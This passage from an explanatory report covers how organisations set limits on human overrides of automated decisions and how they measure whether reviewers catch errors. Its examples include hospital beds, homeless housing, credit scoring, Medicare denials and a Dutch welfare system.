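The calculation works backwards from the last night, when she has no later night to save the override for and so uses it if there is any gain at all. With two nights left, keeping the override is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the average gain on the last night. The chance that tonight's gain is larger than x is 0.5 × e^(−x), which is about 30 per cent for x = 0.5.

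With three nights left, keeping the override is worth that 0.5 plus the extra gain she can expect from the middle night. The chance that the middle night's gain passes 0.5 is about 0.30, and exponential gains that pass a threshold exceed it by 1 on average. The extra is therefore about 0.30 × 1, and the new threshold is about 0.80.

| Nights left | Value of keeping the override | Chance that she uses it tonight |
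|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |

If Mrs Ortega would gain 0.7 from the bed, the doctor should leave her on the ward on the first night but move her on the second. On the first night, the doctor does best, on average, by following the ranking even though she knows it is wrong.

Over the three nights, the ranking is wrong 1.5 times on average, and she corrects it about 0.73 times. By waiting for larger gains, she gets about 1.03 of the 1.5 units of benefit that unlimited overrides would bring. If she used her override on the first error she saw, she would get only 0.88 units. A second override would lower the first night's threshold from 0.80 to about 0.20, and Mrs Ortega would get the bed.

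The model assumes that the doctor knows each gain exactly and never makes a wrong override. Real staff make mistakes, so the model overstates how well they would use their overrides. An override that fails the break-even test isn't worth making, even if plenty are left.

### Rare, very large gains

If every gain were ten times larger, keeping an override would also be worth ten times as much, so the doctor would use it just as often. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for any number of periods and overrides, provided that gains in different periods are independent. How often she should override depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, meaning how common small gains are compared with large ones, but not on their overall size.

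They illustrate this with a caseworker who has one override to use over two periods, and compare two distributions of household benefit with the same average. Under the distribution with fewer extreme values, the caseworker should override in the first period if the gain is at least 0.37, which happens about 33 per cent of the time. Under the other, very large benefits are more common, so the threshold rises to 0.58 and the chance of an override in the first period falls to 28 per cent.

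A caseworker with a limited number of overrides has good reason to save some when most exceptions help a little and a rare one prevents a disaster, such as a housing place that gets a family out of immediate danger. If she uses them all on small improvements, she will have none left for that family. If the gains are all fairly similar, she has little reason to wait. Two teams with the same quota could therefore be right to use it at very different rates, and a manager can't tell from the rates alone which team is using it well.

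### Homeless households in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from St. Louis, where caseworkers placed homeless households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and more stable. The records cover 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers had no scoring formula to follow or override, so the researchers reconstructed the usual practice with a short decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions based on 34 facts about each household. They counted the 21.3 per cent of placements that differed from the tree's predictions as overrides. Some of these may be errors in the tree, and more flexible models gave rates as low as 18.8 per cent.

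Caseworkers' overrides varied with the number of places available. When 4.4 more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would send a household to shelter when the tree had assigned it to transitional housing fell by 19 per cent. This fits the model, since an override means giving up less when places are free, much as it did when the doctor had a second override. It also fits the simpler idea that people give out more of something when they have more of it, so Pokharel and colleagues treat the result only as a check that the data are consistent with the model.

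The timing is harder to interpret. The odds of an override were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41 per cent lower in December than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins. Caseworkers who faced fairly similar gains might well use their overrides early like this. But Pokharel and colleagues caution that staffing and intake schedules could also explain the pattern. Fewer people work at weekends, and a household that waits until Monday may arrive in a worse state than a typical weekday case. The researchers also tested whether spare places mattered more as the fiscal year went on, and found no evidence that they did.

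In the records, the households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing had larger estimated gains from the move than almost any random group of the same size, but they were also less vulnerable. The caseworkers seem to have been good at finding people who would benefit, somewhat to the disadvantage of the people in greatest need.

### How lenders track overrides

Lenders that use credit scores set a cut-off and then have to decide how strictly to apply it. An employee who approves an applicant below the cut-off makes a low-side override, and one who refuses an applicant who passed makes a high-side override. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, says in its 2021 handbook *Credit Card Lending* that banks generally set limits on both kinds. They also track overrides by reason, by score band and by the employee who approved the credit.

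The handbook recommends comparing low-side overrides with loans just above the cut-off. Applicants just above it were approved on their score alone, while an employee chose each of those below it for a reason, so the best of those chosen should repay more reliably. In the handbook's example table, where the cut-off appears to be 650, 8 per cent of loans in the band just below it went bad, compared with 5 per cent in the band just above. A bank with those figures should ask what information its staff relied on when they approved the loans below the cut-off. It can't run the same check on high-side overrides, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

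Most large lenders also limit discretion by score: software approves applicants with high scores and refuses those with low ones, so underwriters see only the borderline cases. This saves time, but a borderline score isn't always a sign that a person can help. A person can also help when the score isn't borderline, as in Mr Lowe's case, where a phone call would change the outcome. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compared ways of choosing which cases people should review when they can review only a fixed share. One method picked the cases where the model's best options were nearly tied, and another picked those where a person's answer was most likely to lead to a better decision. The paper tested them in a setting where human input could often improve the decision. When people reviewed 5 per cent of cases, the second method did better than the first for 20 of 25 combinations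 of reviewer and task and worse for two, and when they reviewed half, it did better for all 25.

Regulators have treated loose overrides as a discrimination risk. In September 1999 the Justice Department took action against Deposit Guaranty National Bank, which lent in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. The *Complaint* alleged that individual loan officers could override scores on home improvement loans, that they applied inconsistent criteria and documented them poorly, and that the bank monitored them inadequately. The bank was allegedly at least three times as likely to reject Black applicants as similar white applicants. It denied this and said there were legitimate reasons for the difference.

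Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, the bank paid $3 million into a compensation fund, and branch loan officers lost the power to make these judgements. The bank's new owner had already introduced a percentage limit on overrides and reserved the more important ones for a few senior managers. It also had senior staff review every refusal. This review matters because a percentage limit alone would not stop discrimination. An officer with a small quota could use all of it for white applicants.

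Federal pressure on lenders has eased this year. On 21 July 2026, the main federal rule on credit discrimination stopped covering disparate impact, the kind of claim Mobley is making against Workday (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The OCC (2026) also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, in which it had told banks to review how their overrides performed. The government accused Deposit Guaranty of intentional discrimination, which is still illegal. But the OCC built that case on statistical comparisons, and regulators who make fewer comparisons will probably find fewer such cases.

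Lenders still have commercial reasons to track how often they override credit scores. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* notes that overrides can widen access to credit, but that frequent overrides suggest the score doesn't match the lender's goals.

### A quota, an alert level or no limit

A hard quota on exceptions makes costs predictable and stops any one employee from abandoning the rule. It also gives staff a reason to save overrides for the cases that matter most. If the supply of the benefit is fixed, the organisation has no choice but to limit exceptions. For example, a hospital with one free bed can't make exceptions for two patients on the same night.

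Quotas do more damage where the organisation could have afforded the exception. Suppose the city's reviewers would excuse half of the 400 late forms flagged each week. If the city capped overrides at 10 per cent, reviewers could continue payments for only 40 people. The other 160 would each lose €150 a week although a reviewer had found in their favour. If Mr Lowe's case came up on Thursday, after the fortieth override, his reviewer would have to confirm the decision to stop his payments even though she knew it was wrong.

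A quota also makes decisions depend on when cases arise. The doctor in the three-night example should pass over a gain of 0.7 on the first night but accept almost any gain on the last. If a monthly quota resets on the 1st, an employee with overrides left on the 30th has reason to grant weaker requests than those she refused on the 2nd. This undermines equal treatment, which is one of the main reasons for having a rule.

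Without a limit, exceptions can become the rule. The bail judges described earlier overruled most of the algorithm's recommendations to detain. This can happen gradually, as when a reviewer at the city excuses one claimant who simply forgot the form. The next forgetful claimant asks for the same treatment, and refusing seems unfair. A year later, reviewers are continuing payments in 390 of every 400 cases, and the 28-day deadline is rarely enforced. The deadline may have been too harsh, but nobody with the authority to abolish it decided to, and the city can no longer rely on the forms to find out whose income has changed.

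An alert level is usually a better choice. When overrides pass it, someone reads the cases, but staff can keep making exceptions in the meantime. American lenders may have worked with an informal version. An undated answer on BankersOnline, a trade site, reports "word on the street" that OCC examiners looked for possible discrimination once a lender overrode more than 10 per cent of scores, though no written procedure said so. The main weakness of alerts is that people may treat them as quotas. If lenders believe that 11 per cent brings an examiner, some will stop at 9. The city can reduce this risk by adding a second alert for reviewers who almost never override, and by making clear that an alert leads to a review of the files, not a reprimand.

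The alert level also has to allow for chance. Suppose a reviewer handles 50 cases a week and overrides half of them on average. If the alert goes off whenever she overrides fewer than 20 or more than 30, chance alone will set it off about one week in eight. With 12 reviewers, that is more than one false alarm a week, and managers will soon ignore them. If the city applies the same 40 to 60 per cent range to four weeks of cases at a time, it should get less than one false alarm a year from the whole team.

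Corrections of factual errors shouldn't count towards any limit. If the software recorded a form as missing when it was in the post room, the reviewer is fixing the record, not making an exception. Where a quota is unavoidable, staff should be able to escalate a strong case after the quota runs out, and they should record each error they had to leave uncorrected. Without that record, managers will see the savings from the quota but not the harm to the people it turned away.

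## Testing whether human review corrects errors

The override rate is weak evidence of whether reviewers catch mistakes, though an alert on it can help a manager choose which files to read. The rate can be low because the system is accurate, because reviewers defer to it or, as in Australian home care, because most overrides are banned.

TechDispatch cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. An auditor can find out whether officers are allowed to depart from the recommendations by reading the officers' instructions and asking them. To tell whether the high rate reflects accurate recommendations or deference to the system, the auditor also has to know how often the recommendations were wrong.

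### What 200 overrides can hide

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 of them wrong. Reviewers override 200 outcomes, and 150 of those overrides are right.

| | System wrong | System right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers override | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Reviewers accept | 350 | 9,450 | 9,800 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The reviewers catch 150 of the 500 errors, or 30 per cent, and 75 per cent of their overrides are right. They also introduce 50 new errors, so 400 remain, and the error rate falls from 5 to 4 per cent.

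The reviewers override 30 per cent of the wrong outcomes but only about 0.5 per cent of the correct ones, so they clearly have some ability to tell the two apart. If they had picked 200 cases at random, only about 10 overrides would have been right, and the error rate would have risen to 6.8 per cent. The same override rate of 2 per cent could produce a final error rate anywhere from 3 per cent, if every override were right, to 7 per cent, if every one were wrong.

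A manager needs to know both the share of errors that reviewers catch and the share of their overrides that are right. A reviewer can score perfectly on the first measure by rejecting every decision, and on the second by overriding only the most obvious error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise counts the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the system.

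An override should count as right only if the new outcome is right. An assessor who moves someone from level 3 to level 6, when the correct level is 4, has noticed an error without correcting it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food assistance, treats detection and correction separately. AI flags 80 per cent of the detectable errors and reviewers correct 80 per cent of those, so 64 per cent of detectable errors get fixed. If either rate alone drops to 60 per cent, only 48 per cent do. Measuring both rates shows whether the flags or the reviewers need to improve.

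The 30 per cent in the example could also arise because reviewers failed to correct errors in the cases they opened, or because they never opened many of the cases with errors. If they opened only 2,000 of the 10,000 cases, and those contained 200 of the errors, they corrected 75 per cent of the errors they saw. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, also points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers.

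### Review times and differences between reviewers

The software's logs already contain some useful evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI models that write and test software, proposes comparing the median review time with the time available for a decision. Comparing the median with the time a competent reviewer needs is also useful. If a file takes ten minutes to read and the median review lasts 40 seconds, most reviews can't be thorough. A long review time is weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

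The paper also compares the override rate with the system's measured error rate. It concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That conclusion does not follow from a small number of cases. If the system errs in 1 per cent of cases, a reviewer has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no errors in 50 cases. Over thousands of cases the comparison is sound, and it gives an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers caught. The reviewers in the example overrode 200 outcomes when 500 were wrong, so they caught at most 40 per cent of the errors.

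Differences in how often reviewers override outcomes can reveal mistakes in their reviews if the software assigns cases at random. Suppose two reviewers each get 1,000 cases, with about 50 errors in each batch. One overrides 10 outcomes, so she misses at least about 40 errors. The other overrides 60, so at least about 10 of his overrides are wrong. If a supervisor gives the hardest cases to the most experienced reviewer, the same gap may only reflect differences between the cases.

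### Finding the errors that nobody noticed

A real organisation wouldn't know that its system made 500 errors, because its records show only the errors that someone noticed. To estimate the total, it needs people who were not involved to decide a random sample of cases again, using the original evidence and without seeing the earlier decisions. The sample has to include approvals as well as refusals, people who never appealed, and cases that no reviewer opened. For the hospital's ward-administrator job, that means drawing the sample from all 1,000 applications, removing the software's ranking, and mixing rejected applications with shortlisted ones before a second recruiter reads them.

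*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), is a good model. The inspector general drew a random sample of 250 requests for advance approval that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in one week of June 2019. Three were ineligible. Coding experts checked the other 247 against Medicare's rules, and doctors judged medical need where the rules required it. A service counted as medically necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed.

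The inspector general estimated that 13 per cent of the 12,273 eligible refusals that week, or about 1,600, were of requests that met Medicare's rules. Within three months, the insurers reversed roughly a quarter of these (3 per cent of refusals), mostly after an appeal.

The auditors sampled a smaller share of cases from the insurers with the most refusals, to spare them some paperwork, rather than taking one in fifty from every insurer. They then weighted the results, so that each case from the two largest groups of refusals stood for about 104 refusals and each case from the nine smallest for about 21. Any organisation that samples some groups more heavily has to weight its results in this way before it calculates an overall error rate. TechDispatch recommends extra sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, which is sensible but makes weighting essential.

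One sampled case can also expose a fault that affects many other cases. In a parallel sample of refused payments, an insurer found that its software had chosen the wrong tax number for a physical therapist. The insurer reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

The inspector general's method had limits:

- It covered only refusals, so it can't show how often insurers wrongly approved something.
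- The doctors knew that an insurer had refused every request they saw.
- Guidance on insurers' own clinical criteria was so vague that the inspector general could not always tell whether the regulator would consider a refusal improper.

The people who decide the sample again will also make mistakes, and even a few can distort the result. If they caught all 500 errors in the example but also wrongly faulted 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions, they would report an error rate of 6.9 per cent instead of 5. It helps to have two people decide each case separately and to publish how often they disagree.

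The EDPS checklist gives 10 per cent as an example of a sampling rate, but the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many errors the sample contains. At this error rate, a 10 per cent sample of 500 cases would contain only two or three errors, so the estimate would be nearly useless.

The organisation can test review of the 10,000 cases with less work by first deciding all 200 overrides again. This shows that 150 were right and 50 wrong, so review removed 100 errors overall. The organisation then decides a random 600 of the 9,800 accepted outcomes again. If 21 of them are wrong, or 3.5 per cent, reviewers missed about 343 errors in all and caught 150 ÷ (150 + 343), or 30 per cent. Even after 800 repeat decisions, this estimate is fairly rough, with a 95 per cent interval of 22 to 40 per cent. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true value about 19 times in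 20.

### Planted errors

An organisation can also put known errors in front of reviewers and count how many they catch. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI-written replies to 18 patients' messages. Four replies contained errors, and between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal with them adequately, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

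Those doctors were working in a simulation, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI uses artificial tasks or is largely conceptual. An organisation therefore can't rely on published figures for how often reviewers catch errors and has to measure how often its own reviewers do.

Suppose the city plants 50 wrong outcomes among its housing-benefit cases and reviewers catch 15. The estimate is 30 per cent, and one standard formula for the 95 per cent interval is

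(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96. With p = 0.3 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 19 to 44 per cent. With 60 caught out of 200, it narrows to between 24 and 37 per cent.

Fifty tests are enough to show that these reviewers miss more errors than they catch, but too few to measure a modest improvement. If they caught 22 out of 50 after a training course, the difference could easily be due to chance. The results are even less useful for ranking individual reviewers. With 12 reviewers, each would see about four planted errors, and someone who normally catches 30 per cent would miss all four about a quarter of the time.

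The interval also allows only for chance, not for the possibility that the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, as swapped digits were for the people who checked emissions figures. The best test cases therefore come from the real errors found in the random sample. The city should also plant some correct outcomes that look odd, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

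People may work differently when they know they are being tested. This may inflate accuracy in open tests, according to *Blind testing in firearms*, a study of forensic examiners. For this reason, the Houston Forensic Science Center adds blind tests to its annual open ones (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). The laboratory creates samples and submits them as ordinary cases. To make the tests look real, it first studied how each section receives its evidence.

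### Keeping real people out of the test

Invented test cases, like Houston's, are the safest. The city's invented claimant would need a payment history and a phone number that someone on the test team answers, because a good reviewer will call it. Someone outside the review team would keep the list of test cases, and the software would stop any payment or letter resulting from them. The city could also reuse closed cases with the identifying details changed.

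Tests that use invented cases need more care when the benefit is scarce. An invented patient must never hold a real bed, and an invented job applicant must be taken off the shortlist before interviews so that the next real applicant can move up. Tests also take time from real cases. Fifty tests at 30 minutes each take 25 hours, so the city should add those hours to its staffing.

Nobody should test reviewers by changing the outcome of a live case, since the person concerned would suffer if the reviewer missed the change. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) limits deliberately planted anomalies to tests that don't affect individuals or impair operators' performance.

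Staff can know that tests happen without knowing which cases are tests, as in airport security. Software inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught or missed each one. TechDispatch recommends this method because people become less vigilant when real failures are rare. By that reasoning, the doctors' results may overstate how well they would catch rarer errors, since more than a fifth of their messages contained errors.

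### Why appeals mislead

Appeals are easy to count, but people choose whether to appeal, and those who do are not typical. As with the Australian reconsiderations, a high success rate among them therefore can't be read as the error rate for all decisions.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed against 18 per cent of refusals, and insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. For every 1,000 refusals, there were 180 appeals and 171 reversals. If every appeal was decided correctly, between 17 and 99 per cent of all refusals were wrong, depending on how many of the 820 unappealed refusals were wrong.

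In the random sample from 2019, 13 per cent of refusals were wrong. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that in the same year people appealed only 7.5 per cent of refusals but won more than eight in ten appeals. Treating that success rate as the error rate would have overstated the error rate about sixfold. Counting only successful appeals would have missed about half of the wrong refusals, and possibly more because some appeals succeed only after the patient's doctor adds a missing document. Insurers reversed every wrong refusal in the sample that someone appealed.

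Success rates also depend on who hears the appeal. ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* reports that, for inpatient rehabilitation, they ranged from 14 to 86 per cent across insurers. Comparisons also need a baseline. When patients appealed nursing-facility refusals issued by naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, insurers reversed 97 per cent of them, but the figure for all refusals was 95 per cent.

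Many wronged people never appeal. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that they may not know the procedure or may fear that using it will count against them. It recommends testing whether people can actually use the procedure, whether a different person re-examines the case, and whether the same errors recur. Appeals also rarely reveal wrong approvals, because someone who gets more than the rules allow has no reason to complain.

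The reasons people give are more useful than the success rate of appeals. DLA Piper argues that when appeals repeatedly succeed, an organisation should fix the cause as well as the individual cases.

### Auditing and institutionalised distrust

TechDispatch calls for regular external audits of the staff as well as the software. Auditors should examine whether staff rely on the system uncritically, when they see its output, whether the screen gives them enough information, and whether their employer welcomes disagreement. TechDispatch also recommends collecting feedback from affected people through forms, appeals and anonymous reports, and telling them what changed as a result. A feedback form would miss people like Mr Lowe, so the city would also have to telephone some of the people whose payments it stopped.

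Sampling usually finds an error after the harm has happened, and only in the cases it includes. The Medicare example suggests a partial remedy, which is to search for other cases with the same fault whenever sampling finds an error.

The people who run these checks may have reasons to find little. A head of service who bought the software may not want to report that reviewers miss 70 per cent of its errors. TechDispatch discusses a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux called institutionalised distrust, which borrows from democratic theory the idea that institutions earn trust by planning for failure, bias and self-interest. It has six principles:

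- The organisation justifies the system and its goals in a detailed report.
- Auditors and review panels serve limited terms or rotate.
- More than one person or body takes part in oversight decisions.
- Each oversight body has a narrow mandate.
- Affected people can go to court.
- The organisation publishes how oversight works and how well it performed in tests.

For the city, this would mean that someone other than the head of service draws the random sample, and that the results are published even when they are embarrassing. Publication matters most, because an unpublished test is easy to stop running. But TechDispatch cites a study suggesting that the approach may fail where the organisation's own norms are biased. Two reviewers from the same office may share a prejudice, and rotating in a third colleague won't remove it. Laux himself says the approach would not guarantee risk-free systems.

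### Failure scenarios from a public register

Error rates show how often review fails, but not always why. Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch city's register to work out how its safeguards could fail. They studied Avola, software that applies written welfare law to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. Eight people contributed through interviews, surveys or workshops: four from the city, two from the municipal ombudsman and two from civil society organisations.

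The method comes from industrial safety. Analysts name a loss to prevent, such as the wrongful refusal of a benefit. They then map who controls each part of the process and what information reaches them, identify actions that could be unsafe, and describe how those could lead to the loss. De Troya and colleagues produced four scenarios:

| Safeguard | How it could fail | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
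| Caseworker | Accepts a result based on outdated records, because the software seems simply to apply the law | Plant an invented case with an outdated record |
| Complaints procedure | Treats each complaint separately, so nobody sees a recurring fault | Trace several complaints about one fault and see whether they reach the designer |
| Ombudsman | Gets documents that mention "legal tests" but don't describe them | Ask for the tests and their results |
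| Courts and public pressure | Have no error figures to use as evidence | Ask for the measured error rate |

The last column is a suggestion, since de Troya and colleagues did not run such tests. They also found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and the scenarios describe only what could go wrong.

But the researchers found that the register stated only that the city had carried out its impact assessments, without giving the findings. In the fundamental-rights assessment, which the researchers obtained, the answer about error measurement was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. The city can't know that errors are marginal if it hasn't counted them. Rule-based software like Avola needs this scrutiny as much as AI does, because staff may assume that it can't be wrong.

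### When to change the rule, retrain reviewers or suspend the system

The organisation should decide in advance what it will do about bad results, before anyone has a particular result to defend.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers keep making the same correct override, or appeals keep succeeding on the same ground | Change the rule and reopen similar past cases |
| Reviewers have enough time, information and authority but miss most planted errors | Retrain them on the errors they missed |
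| Too many overrides are wrong to pass the break-even test | Retrain reviewers, or limit overrides to the kinds of case they judge well |
| One fault may be affecting many live cases | Suspend the affected part until someone finds the cause |
| More errors remain after review than the organisation has agreed to tolerate | Suspend the system |

Retraining does little for reviewers who lack time or fear blame. If reviewers frequently override the system correctly, the system itself needs fixing, however good they are.

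The limit for suspension has to allow for sampling error. Suppose the city tolerates errors in up to 3 per cent of final decisions, and a random sample of 600 contains 24 errors, or 4 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from 2.7 to 5.9 per cent, so the true rate may still be within the limit. If the city can easily reverse the mistakes and repay people, it could keep the system running while it takes a larger sample. If the mistakes do lasting harm, the city should suspend the system unless the whole interval is below 3 per cent. Managers who want to keep such a system would then have to collect enough evidence to show that it is safe.
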